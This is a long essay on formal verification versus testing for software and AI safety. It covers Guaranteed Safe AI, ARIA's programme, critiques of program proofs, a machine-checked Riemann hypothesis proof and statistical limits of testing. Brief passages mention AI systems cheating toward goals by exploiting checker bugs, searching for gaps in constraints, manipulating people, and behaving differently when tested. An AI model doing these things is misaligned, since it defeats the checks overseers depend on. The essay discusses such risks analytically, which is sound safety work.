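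A true theorem has no exceptions, so no attacker, however capable, can find an input that violates it. Attackers can only target the theorem's assumptions.

### Tegmark and Omohundro

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro based a programme for AI on this point in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Its subtitle is "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Both men also co-wrote the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which summarises the proposal.

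Tegmark and Omohundro want to start with small *provably compliant systems*: sensors, memory chips and processors, each with a proof from physics that it meets its specification. Larger systems would combine these parts, and their proofs would use the proofs for the parts. They start with hardware because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. The specification of each part would therefore cover tampering. For example, a sensor might have to detect any attempt to open it and respond by erasing its secret keys.

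Some of the applications they propose need no theory of human values. These include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time, and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. The last of these looks feasible because a list of forbidden DNA sequences is a precise specification. Biologists would have to judge whether the list contains every sequence that could start an epidemic.

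For learned systems, Tegmark and Omohundro suggest replacing the network, or its most important parts, with ordinary code. An AI system could write the code directly, or researchers could use automated tools to work out which algorithm a network has learned and rewrite it as code that people can verify. A program of a few hundred lines could check the proof, as a proof assistant's kernel does, so nobody would have to trust the system that found it. Having AI search for proofs makes them easier to produce, but rewriting a network works only if its behaviour has a description short enough to extract and verify.

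### The Guaranteed Safe AI architecture

Dalrymple and colleagues make a broader proposal that doesn't require changing the network. They call an AI system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which has three components.

A *world model* describes mathematically what happens in the world when the AI system produces a given output. A *safety specification* defines which of those outcomes are acceptable, or limits the probability of unacceptable ones. A *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification in the modelled world. Without a world model, one can prove statements only about outputs, such as "the controller sends 'off'", and not about results, such as "the water does not boil".

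The world model has to contain everything relevant to the specification. If the specification mentions harm to people, the model must include people. Since nobody can predict people accurately, the model may list a set of actions they might take, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for each one. A larger set makes the guarantee safer to rely on but harder to obtain. For example, if the model allows other drivers to do anything at all, hardly any way of driving can be proved safe.

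The guarantee is only as good as the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how model errors weaken it. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and at each step the model is wrong with probability at most ε. Then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that lower bound is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues answer critics who think the world is too complex to model by saying that every safety argument makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

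They grade each ingredient by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned simulator that nobody can inspect | Judgement of a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, checked against scientists' own models | Ordinary language, which an AI system interprets | Standard set of tests |
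| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a few easily defined properties | Test templates with random details |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics | Logical formula that uses networks to recognise human concepts | Automatic search for failures, from outputs alone |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Built by AI from parts that people have audited | The same search, using the system's internal states |
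| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof that people can read |

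Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator is readable, but nobody understands the simulator. One system may also use models at different levels, such as a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

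### A self-driving car

One of their examples is a self-driving car. Its specification is a "rulebook" of traffic and safety rules, with an order of priority for when they conflict. The world model covers the car's components, other road users, the shape of the road, the time of day and the weather. Networks inside the car may recognise objects, predict movements and choose actions.

For example, suppose the car must always be able to stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. In the world model, the car takes half a second to react, and its brakes then slow it by at least 6 metres per second every second. At speed v, the car therefore stops within v/2 + v²/12 metres, which is about 43 metres at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour). If the road is clear for 50 metres, the verifier can approve that speed, however the network chose it.

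On ice the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and it would need 210 metres to stop from the same speed. The proof would still be valid, but the car would crash. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore include a monitor that checks the model's assumptions as the car drives, and a backup controller that follows fewer rules and relies on weaker assumptions. A backup that assumes icy brakes and 50 metres of clear road has to stay below about 34 kilometres an hour. The monitor also has to predict the ice, because a car that first detects it at 72 kilometres an hour can no longer stop in time.

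The example also offers a partial answer to the pedestrian problem. No one can define "the picture shows a pedestrian" in terms of pixels, but "the car hits nobody" has a workable definition in terms of positions and speeds. Dalrymple and colleagues take the idea of specifying the whole vehicle, instead of each network in it, from earlier work by Sanjit Seshia and others. The difficulty remains in the world model, which must specify how often, and in what conditions, the network fails to see a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues expect to learn parts of that model from data, so the assumptions behind the guarantee for the whole car include an experimental result.

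### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to build this architecture is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024 with £59 million and Dalrymple as director. The plan had three parts. Mathematicians would design languages for world models, specifications and proofs. A new non-profit team would receive £18 million to train AI systems to use these languages. Other teams would apply the results to problems such as running an electricity grid. If these demonstrations succeeded, ARIA hoped for agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a *gatekeeper*, a system that passes on only outputs that come with a guarantee. The applications part had nine teams in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

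In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million project shortly before applications closed and decided to expand the work on mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple said that AI companies' models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably learn the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants.

ARIA then dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because the original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this had turned out to be false. Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, succeeded him as director.

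In her revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. She also reported that ARIA had earlier decided to put the £18 million into the mathematical tools, which AI agents are now supposed to use to produce large amounts of verified software. The main target has thus shifted from proving that an AI system acts safely to having AI systems prove that other software is secure, although the theoretical work still covers networks that control physical equipment. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, specifications and assumptions will make up a growing share of what people have to trust, so one branch of the programme is developing ways for people to audit them.

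By late 2026 ARIA had chosen eight cybersecurity projects, with £22 million between them. Their targets range from software that confines AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still calling for more teams, and it asks for machine-checked proofs with clearly stated assumptions. It evidently does not intend proof to replace testing, since a separate team will attack each verified system to see whether it withstands the attacks.

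The programme has so far produced mostly groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, seven of them closed, which together are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. One applications team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA is funding the software company Galois to develop a benchmark that measures how well AI systems reason formally about code. Neither the programme page nor Ammann's plan names an AI system in ordinary use that has the kind of guarantee described in the original plan. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

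### Is proof necessary, or only the strongest evidence?

The counting argument shows that a claim about every case needs proof when there are too many cases to try. It doesn't follow that safety needs proof, because a system that fails very rarely may be safe enough, and samples can support a claim that failures are rare. That conclusion also requires the premise that even rare failures are intolerable, which is plausible where attackers seek them out or where a single failure would be a catastrophe.

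Tegmark and Omohundro claim in their subtitle that proof is necessary. Dijkstra's dictum is only about what tests can show. Hoare recommended proofs largely to save money, since he estimated that removing errors could take two thirds or more of a project's budget. He also expected proofs of substantial programs to remain uncommon until people had much more powerful techniques, and to be difficult even then.

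Dalrymple and colleagues say they will argue that their approach is necessary, but what they consider necessary includes more than proof. They expect developers to need an explicit world model for systems that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on their own. The safety case, the structured argument that such a system is acceptably safe, may rest on theory, experiment or both. For instance, a level 8 verifier runs tests and calculates how much the tests have left uncovered.

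They support their position with the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. As engineers came to understand the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence for quantitative theory but weaker evidence for proof over experiment, because engineers learn the strength of steel and concrete by testing them.

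ARIA's claims have become more modest. In an earlier version of its programme page, ARIA warned that nobody could rely on current techniques to make advanced AI safe. In its call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026) still says that a proof can rule out whole classes of attack on software, but promises only that this would make successful attacks more expensive and let defenders focus on the remaining weaknesses.

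## The view that knowledge of a running system rests on experiment

Since the 1970s, critics have argued that program proofs add little to what people know about a system in use. Some think there is no good reason to believe the proofs, because nobody reads them. Others accept the proofs but object that they are about a description of the program, whereas a running system is a physical object that people can learn about only by observing it.

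### How mathematicians come to trust a theorem

Hoare wanted programming to become more like mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, replied that people who said this had misunderstood mathematics. Mathematicians write proofs to convince other mathematicians, and almost never write out every formal step. Colleagues then listen to the argument, referees check it, and readers restate it in their own terms. Later authors generalise the theorem, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Mathematicians treat a theorem as established if it survives all this.

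The paper gives several examples of why a proof alone is not enough. In 1879 Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ, and eleven years passed before Heawood found a fatal flaw in it. In 1945 *Time* magazine wrongly announced that Rademacher had solved the Riemann hypothesis. An American and a Japanese group of topologists once proved contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then obtained a proof that agreed with the Americans.

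Program proofs get no such scrutiny, because the theorems are full of special cases, the proofs are long and dull, and no colleague wants to hear about them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that people can only believe a verification blindly or not at all. In an earlier version of the paper, they imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and returns some hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", which they didn't expect to reassure anyone.

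They also raised two difficulties unrelated to readers: specifications of real programs are long and complicated, and real programs keep changing. A small change to a program's text can have a large effect on its behaviour, so a proof about last month's version may not apply to today's.

Minor edits to a program can break the proofs about it. Lean (2026), the project behind the proof assistant, reports that this happened when people used Z3, an automatic prover that helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, to verify whole programs. Repairing such proofs may now take much less work. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote about 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to formalise an existing proof. A system that can do this could probably also redo a program's proof after each edit.

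### Machine checking in place of readers

Lawrence Paulson, the computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, returned to the 1979 paper in 2025. He argued that machine checking replaces the readers. A proof assistant's kernel applies the same checks to every step, however long or tedious the proof is.

De Millo and colleagues said that machine checking would not help, because the human prover would still make mistakes that no community would examine. They were wrong about mistakes in the steps of a proof. The two groups of topologists could not have reached their impasse in a proof assistant, because a correct kernel would have rejected whichever proof contained the bad step.

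Human readers can also be worse than machines at checking long proofs. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes a proof, announced by Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson in 1998, that spheres cannot be stacked more tightly than greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees checked it for four years and said they were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then organised a machine-checked version, which was finished in 2014.

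But readers also judge whether a theorem states what its author claims, and a kernel can't do that. It will accept a theorem in which multiples of three are labelled "even numbers". So Paulson's reply applies to checking the proof, and people still have to check the specification. In November 2026 mathematicians had to divide the work this way for a proof far longer than the one in De Millo and colleagues' story.

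### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the claim that all zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2, apart from some well-understood cases. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. The code is some 850 times as long as the imagined proof of the 1970s.

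Nobody has read the proof or would be able to. Alpöge tried to get a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes him as saying he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics.

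A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof. Their reasons, given in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), follow four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the announcement: whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof exploits a fault in Lean.

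The statement was already in Mathlib, so Alpöge didn't write it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in a refereed journal. In the same project, Loeffler and Stoll formalised the theory of the zeta function and related functions, and proved Dirichlet's nineteenth-century theorem about primes. They were able to develop a known theory from these definitions, which is some evidence that the definitions are right. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the Mathlib statement exactly, which rules out a trick such as redefining a symbol to make the theorem trivial.

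Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same file of raw proof steps. Lean is also a general programming language, and cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) had warned that malicious code in a Lean project could spoil the verification. The checkers for the Riemann proof therefore worked on the exported file, which contained only proof steps, so such code could not affect them.

Several kernels then accepted the exported proof, including some written by other people in other programming languages. This check was necessary because kernels have bugs. Mereja reports that in the summer of 2026 a fault in Lean's kernel briefly allowed a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous open problem about whole numbers. The danger grows when an AI system searches for the proof, because it might find a kernel bug before it finds a proof. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*,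 the mathematician Terence Tao says that AI systems given a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. How unlikely that is depends on whether the bugs are independent. If each of five checkers had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting this proof, and the faults were independent, the chance of all five accepting it would be one in ten billion. But if there were a one in 10,000 chance that they shared a fault, nearly all the risk would come from that shared fault. Such a fault could arise if programmers implementing the same logic misunderstood it in the same way, or if the logic itself were inconsistent.

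Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this risk. Each comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. We still rely on experience to trust the computers that ran the programs and the consistency of set theory, which mathematicians have used for over a century without finding a contradiction.

The checks were not quite finished when the communities published their statement. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) kept a public log of them. According to the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), his 22 November update showed that all 175,187 modules had compiled and several other checkers had accepted the whole proof, but the official kernel was still rechecking the complete export. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of an error at approximately zero.

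Official recognition will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, which amounts to the social process that De Millo and colleagues describe.

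There may also be a second proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that, hours after Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo considers the draft far from ready, so for now it adds little support.

Not everyone accepts the machine-checked proof as a replacement for one that people can read. The Association for Human Mathematics, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), objected that no human being understands the proof or can take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm it "with full certainty". The last point is true, but it applies to any long proof, including those that people have read. Mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof of the four-colour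 theorem for eleven years before an error was found in it.

The complaint about understanding is harder to answer. Maksym Radziwill of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?", and that the code does not answer it. Understanding, which a kernel's acceptance of a proof doesn't provide, is also useful for guarantees, because someone who knows why a theorem about a machine holds can often tell what will happen when one of its assumptions fails.

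The Riemann case therefore refutes the claim that people can believe an unread proof only as an act of faith. They have specific evidence for the proof, and anyone with enough computing power can reproduce most of that evidence. But the case is unusually favourable. The statement fits on a line, experts had examined it before anyone had a proof, and number theorists had cared about it for 167 years. The specification of an air traffic control system might take hundreds of pages that only a few people read. De Millo and colleagues' argument about the missing community still applies to such a specification.

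### Is a machine-checked theorem known by experiment?

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which Kempe had tried to prove with a flawed argument. Their proof reduced the problem to more than a thousand arrangements of countries, which they checked by computer because checking them by hand would have taken far too long. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked what kind of knowledge such proofs give.

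Tymoczko held that mathematicians must be able to survey an ordinary proof, meaning go through it and see that each step follows. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of the proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians believed that part because they trusted the machine and its program, which Tymoczko compared to trusting a well-designed experiment. He concluded that the theorem was the first mathematical result known a posteriori, and that mathematics had become partly empirical.

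The evidence for the Riemann proof fits his description well. People ran programs on different machines, compared the results and tried to rule out sources of error, as experimenters do. If every machine had a fault that turned "reject" into "accept", they would be just as confident, and they would be wrong.

One objection to Tymoczko is that human checking is no different in kind from computer checking. A mathematician who reaches page 300 of a proof relies on memory for the first 299 pages and often on other people's word for the theorems the proof cites. If relying on a fallible process makes knowledge empirical, then most mathematical knowledge was empirical long before 1976, and computers changed only which process people rely on.

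Both sides can agree that the Riemann hypothesis is, in Hume's terms, a relation of ideas, which no observation of nature could make false. People's reasons for believing it include facts about computers, but the hypothesis itself is not about computers. This distinction is much less reassuring for a claim about a running program, because that claim is itself about a computer.

### Fetzer's argument

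The philosopher James Fetzer built his case on this difference in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that even a perfect proof could not establish how a program will perform when it runs. He did not think the absence of a social process was the fundamental problem, since a community could in principle start to read program proofs.

His argument has four steps:

1. A deductive proof shows what follows from definitions and axioms, so it can establish claims about abstract objects such as algorithms.
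2. The word "program" can mean an algorithm written down, or something that causes a physical machine to behave in a certain way.
3. How a physical machine behaves depends on its materials and construction and on the laws of nature, which people can know only from experience.
4. A proof can therefore establish what an algorithm yields, but not what will happen when a machine runs it.

Fetzer accused advocates of verification of switching from the first sense of "program" to the second. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance.

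The proof of the division program in Hoare's paper shows that, for 17 divided by 5, the algorithm ends with quotient 3 and remainder 2. If a stray particle then flips one binary digit in the memory chip, changing the 2 to 66, the machine reports a remainder of 66. The proof is still correct, and no further proof about the algorithm could have prevented the error.

Paulson replies that people who verify systems know they are reasoning about a mathematical model, as other engineers do when they calculate the load on a beam. Nobody considers that calculation pointless just because the steel might be faulty. The proof removes design errors, and other methods deal with manufacturing errors.

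This concedes Fetzer's conclusion but makes it matter much less. Fetzer accepted conditional claims of the kind that if the machine carries out each instruction as its description states, the result will be right. Proving such a claim also greatly reduces the testing needed. A tester then needs evidence that the chip subtracts, adds and compares correctly, rather than a sample from 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs for this one program. That evidence also applies to every other program that runs on the chip, and people gather far more of it because they use those instructions constantly.

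Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, went further in *A Vindication of Program Verification* (2015), claiming that Fetzer's argument refutes itself. Fetzer expected his reasoning to persuade readers, but readers follow an argument with their brains, which are physical and sometimes fail. If dependence on an unreliable physical process is enough to defeat a proof about a program, it also defeats Fetzer's argument and every other argument.

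If Fetzer's complaint is that physical processes are an unreliable way to check a proof, Bringsjord's reply is a good answer to both him and Tymoczko. But Fetzer can restate his point without mentioning checking. When a reader follows a proof about division, the brain is only a means of finding out about numbers, and the theorem would be true even if the reader had made a mistake. But the claim that the machine on the desk will display "3, remainder 2" is about the machine, so a physical fault can make it false however well anyone has reasoned. On this reading, Fetzer's conclusion still holds, and it is the same point Hume made about machines.

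### Models and the world

Even with a perfect computer, there would be another gap, between a program's model of the world and the world itself, which the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith described in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). Designers build a program around a model of the part of the world it deals with, and the model has to leave out nearly everything. A proof of correctness relates the program to this model, or to a specification written in its terms. But the program acts in the world, and the proof doesn't relate the model to the world.

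Smith's example is from 5 October 1960, when the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for, so even a flawless proof that the system met its specification would not have prevented the alarm. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time, which the system's model also didn't include.

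Laboratory tests might not have helped, because a tester also works from a model. The tester has to decide which signals to simulate and how the system should respond to each, and a tester who hasn't thought of the moon won't simulate it. Smith's argument counts against many tests as well as against proofs. It supports trying the system in its real surroundings, where things happen that nobody listed in advance. Such trials are also limited, because a warning system will rarely, if ever, face a real attack during them.

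### Dickson's critique of guarantees for AI

Andrew Dickson applied these arguments to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay about proposals such as Guaranteed Safe AI and that of Tegmark and Omohundro. Like Fetzer and Smith, he starts with the gap between a proof's symbols and the physical world.

He also argues that the AI threats that worry people most involve living bodies, societies and large technical systems, which are too complex for anyone to model in enough detail to prove much about them. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything that could start an epidemic, rather than just that it refuses the sequences on a list, would require a model of how any possible sequence affects the human body.

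He adds that predicting what a physical system will do requires good measurements of its present state as well as a good model. In many systems, small errors grow. If an error doubles every hour, measuring the state to one part in a million gives useful predictions for less than a day, because 20 doublings multiply the error by more than a million. Making the measurement a thousand times as precise adds only about ten hours.

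A proof about a physical device also needs someone to confirm that the device still matches its description. Anyone with a copy of the proof can check the mathematics, but not whether somebody has opened the case and replaced a chip. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware that detects tampering. This narrows the problem, but the claim that a sensor detects all tampering is also a claim about a physical object.

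Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, answered critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She wrote that the approach guarantees safety only relative to a world model, and that part of the work is to find out how far to trust that model.

The model does not have to predict everything exactly either. The proof about the self-driving car did not simulate the rubber in the tyres. It assumed only that the brakes slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second, so the conclusion still holds if the true figure is 7 or 9. Cautious bounds like this also reduce the need for precise measurements, because a bound can cover every state consistent with the measurements. This is a good answer to Dickson wherever engineers know a bound that is both safe and tight enough to be useful, as they do for brakes on a dry road but usually do not for the effect of an unfamiliar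 protein on the human body.

Critics pointed out that an AI system can do harm through what it tells people, by deceiving them or persuading them to do something dangerous. Proving that its words are safe would require a model of how people respond to them, and no theory of psychology comes close to providing one. The response is that many valuable uses don't need such a model. A system that writes verified software or balances an electricity grid can deliver its results in a narrow format that leaves it little room to influence anybody.

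That seems right for those uses, but it leaves out systems whose purpose is to talk to people. Including every possible reaction in the model doesn't help, because some listener might do something terrible after hearing almost any sentence. The only option left for such a system is to observe how people react. The approach can still protect people indirectly, for example by securing the laboratory equipment or computer networks that a manipulated person might misuse.

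### Without proof, is catastrophe likely?

A 2019 comment on an AI forum separated two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that proving an advanced AI system safe before using it would be the responsible thing to do. The other is that catastrophe is nearly certain without a proof.

The first claim is about how much care people should take, and someone can accept it while thinking that an unproved system would probably work. The second is a prediction and needs separate support. The weakness of testing doesn't provide that support, because a failure isn't likely just because tests can't exclude it. The Riemann hypothesis went without a proof for 167 years, and most mathematicians were right to believe it anyway.

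The best support for the prediction is that a capable system might search for the rare gaps in its constraints, as an attacker would. How hard a given system searches and how often it succeeds are facts that nobody can derive from definitions.

Fetzer's argument is also a problem for the second claim. No unconditional proof exists about any physical machine, so if only such a proof could prevent catastrophe, nothing could. Anyone who thinks proof would help must therefore accept proofs that rest on tested assumptions, and must say how thoroughly to test those assumptions.

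## The view that proof and testing should be combined, and what testing can establish

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors usually combine proof and experiment. They split the claim that a system is safe into premises and look for the kind of support that suits each one. For the boiler, that means a proof for the controller's rule, tests for the valve, an inspection for the sensor's position, and a boiler expert's judgement for the 90-degree limit. Even a perfect proof about the controller does not make up for an untested valve.

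Testing therefore has to support most of what proof can't reach, and how much it can support is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### Muehlhauser on "provable" security

In MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, argued for combining proof with testing. His main evidence came from cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that any efficient way to break his encryption system would also provide an efficient way to factor very large numbers. People called such systems "provably secure", although nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

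Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break Rabin's system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. The formal definition of an attack had left this out. Security proofs also usually ignore the computer's power consumption and radiation, from which attackers have sometimes recovered secrets. And some proofs are wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a signature scheme with a four-page proof of its main security theorem. The proof contained an unnoticed error, and two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break.

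Muehlhauser concluded that a proof complements testing and gives more confidence than people could otherwise have, but never certainty. He also quoted the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarked that if the logic is consistent, a machine-checked proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten. By contrast, a machine that needs 10,000 parts to work, each of which works with probability 99.99 per cent independently of the others, works only 37 per cent of the time.

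Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's message about advanced AI by writing that a system proved correct "might work", while one without a proof "definitely won't work". His examples are flaws in security proofs, which support the first claim but are no evidence that unproved systems fail.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with an unknown probability p, and a tester runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5 per cent when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. So if p were above 3/n, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

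A thousand trials without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. Raising the confidence level to 99 per cent requires only about half as many trials again, because ln 100 is about 4.6 and ln 20 is about 3. If one trial fails, the 95 per cent limit rises to about 4.7/n. The calculation does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so the rule works as well for a program with 2¹²⁸ inputs as for one with a thousand. This is the best answer to the counting argument for proof, as long as an occasional failure is tolerable.

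The rule assumes that the trials and the later uses come from the same distribution, so it does not solve the problem of induction. It also requires a very large number of trials when the tolerable failure rate is very low. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied it to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109 miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

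A real fleet would probably have some fatal accidents during testing, and testers would then have to estimate the fatality rate. Estimating it to within 20 per cent requires about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of deaths and (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² is about 96. At the human fatality rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

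### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation authorities expect a flight-critical system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by the rule of three takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take about 34 years, and strictly the count starts again whenever somebody changes the program.

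Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that statistical testing cannot establish such figures for software. They also examined whether it would help to have separate teams write the same program and run the versions side by side. If each of two versions fails in one hour out of 30,000, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Testing each version would take only about ten years on one computer, or a month on 120. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately in the 1980s, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A tester can measure how often two versions fail together only by waiting for joint failures, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

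Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by asking what someone should believe after a clean test. Assume that the failure rate per hour is some constant λ, and that at the outset every value of λ seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving another s hours is then

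∫ t·e^(−λt) × e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s).

With s = t this is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has, on this evidence alone, an even chance of running for another year. The chance of surviving a ten-hour flight after 1,000 clean hours is 99 per cent, which is far too low for an airliner. A different starting belief gives a different answer, but nobody can conclude from a test of feasible length that a system fails only once in a billion hours unless something else, such as knowledge of how the engineers built it, had almost convinced them before the test began.

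### The probability of perfection

Proof can supply some of that conviction, and in 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby showed how to include it in the calculation. They considered a safety system with two channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. Channel A is a complicated program that engineers have tested. Channel B is simple enough for engineers to verify formally, and it may be *perfect*, meaning it will never fail however long it runs. A proof doesn't make this certain, because the specification or some other part of the trusted base may be wrong.

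The system fails only if A and B fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Whether B contains a fault was settled before the demand arose, so the fact that a particular demand defeats A does not alter it. Therefore

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

Suppose 3,000 clean trials support a failure rate of one in 1,000 for channel A, and the engineers put the chance of a fault in channel B at one in 1,000. Multiplying these two figures gives a bound of one failure in a million demands. Testing alone would have needed three million clean trials to support that bound. The failure rates of the two channels can't be multiplied in this way, because a demand that is hard for A may also be hard for B.

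The formula treats both numbers as known. In practice people are unsure of them, and their uncertainties about the two may be correlated. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that both teams misunderstood the same requirement, so that A fails on one demand in 100 and B is certainly imperfect. This possibility alone can add as much as another one in a million, doubling the total.

The figure for B is also hard to source. If it comes from a track record, the rule of three applies again, so showing that the chance of imperfection is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 comparable verified programs, none of which ever turned out to have a fault. Probably no industry has such a record. Showing that the chance is below one in ten would take about 30 such programs, and would still reduce the bound tenfold.

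For a network that recognises pedestrians, the probability of perfection is practically zero. The method can still help if the network serves as channel A and a short hand-written program, like the backup controller in the self-driving car, serves as channel B.

### Cases that the tests do not resemble

A clean test record is evidence about later use only if the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet, nobody is searching for failures, and the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. With most earlier software, people could take the last condition for granted.

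Tests can miss problems when they don't resemble real use closely enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model trained to work on one task for a long time. The model did things that none of the tests before deployment had caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI concluded that tests should match real use in the length of the tasks as well as in their kind.

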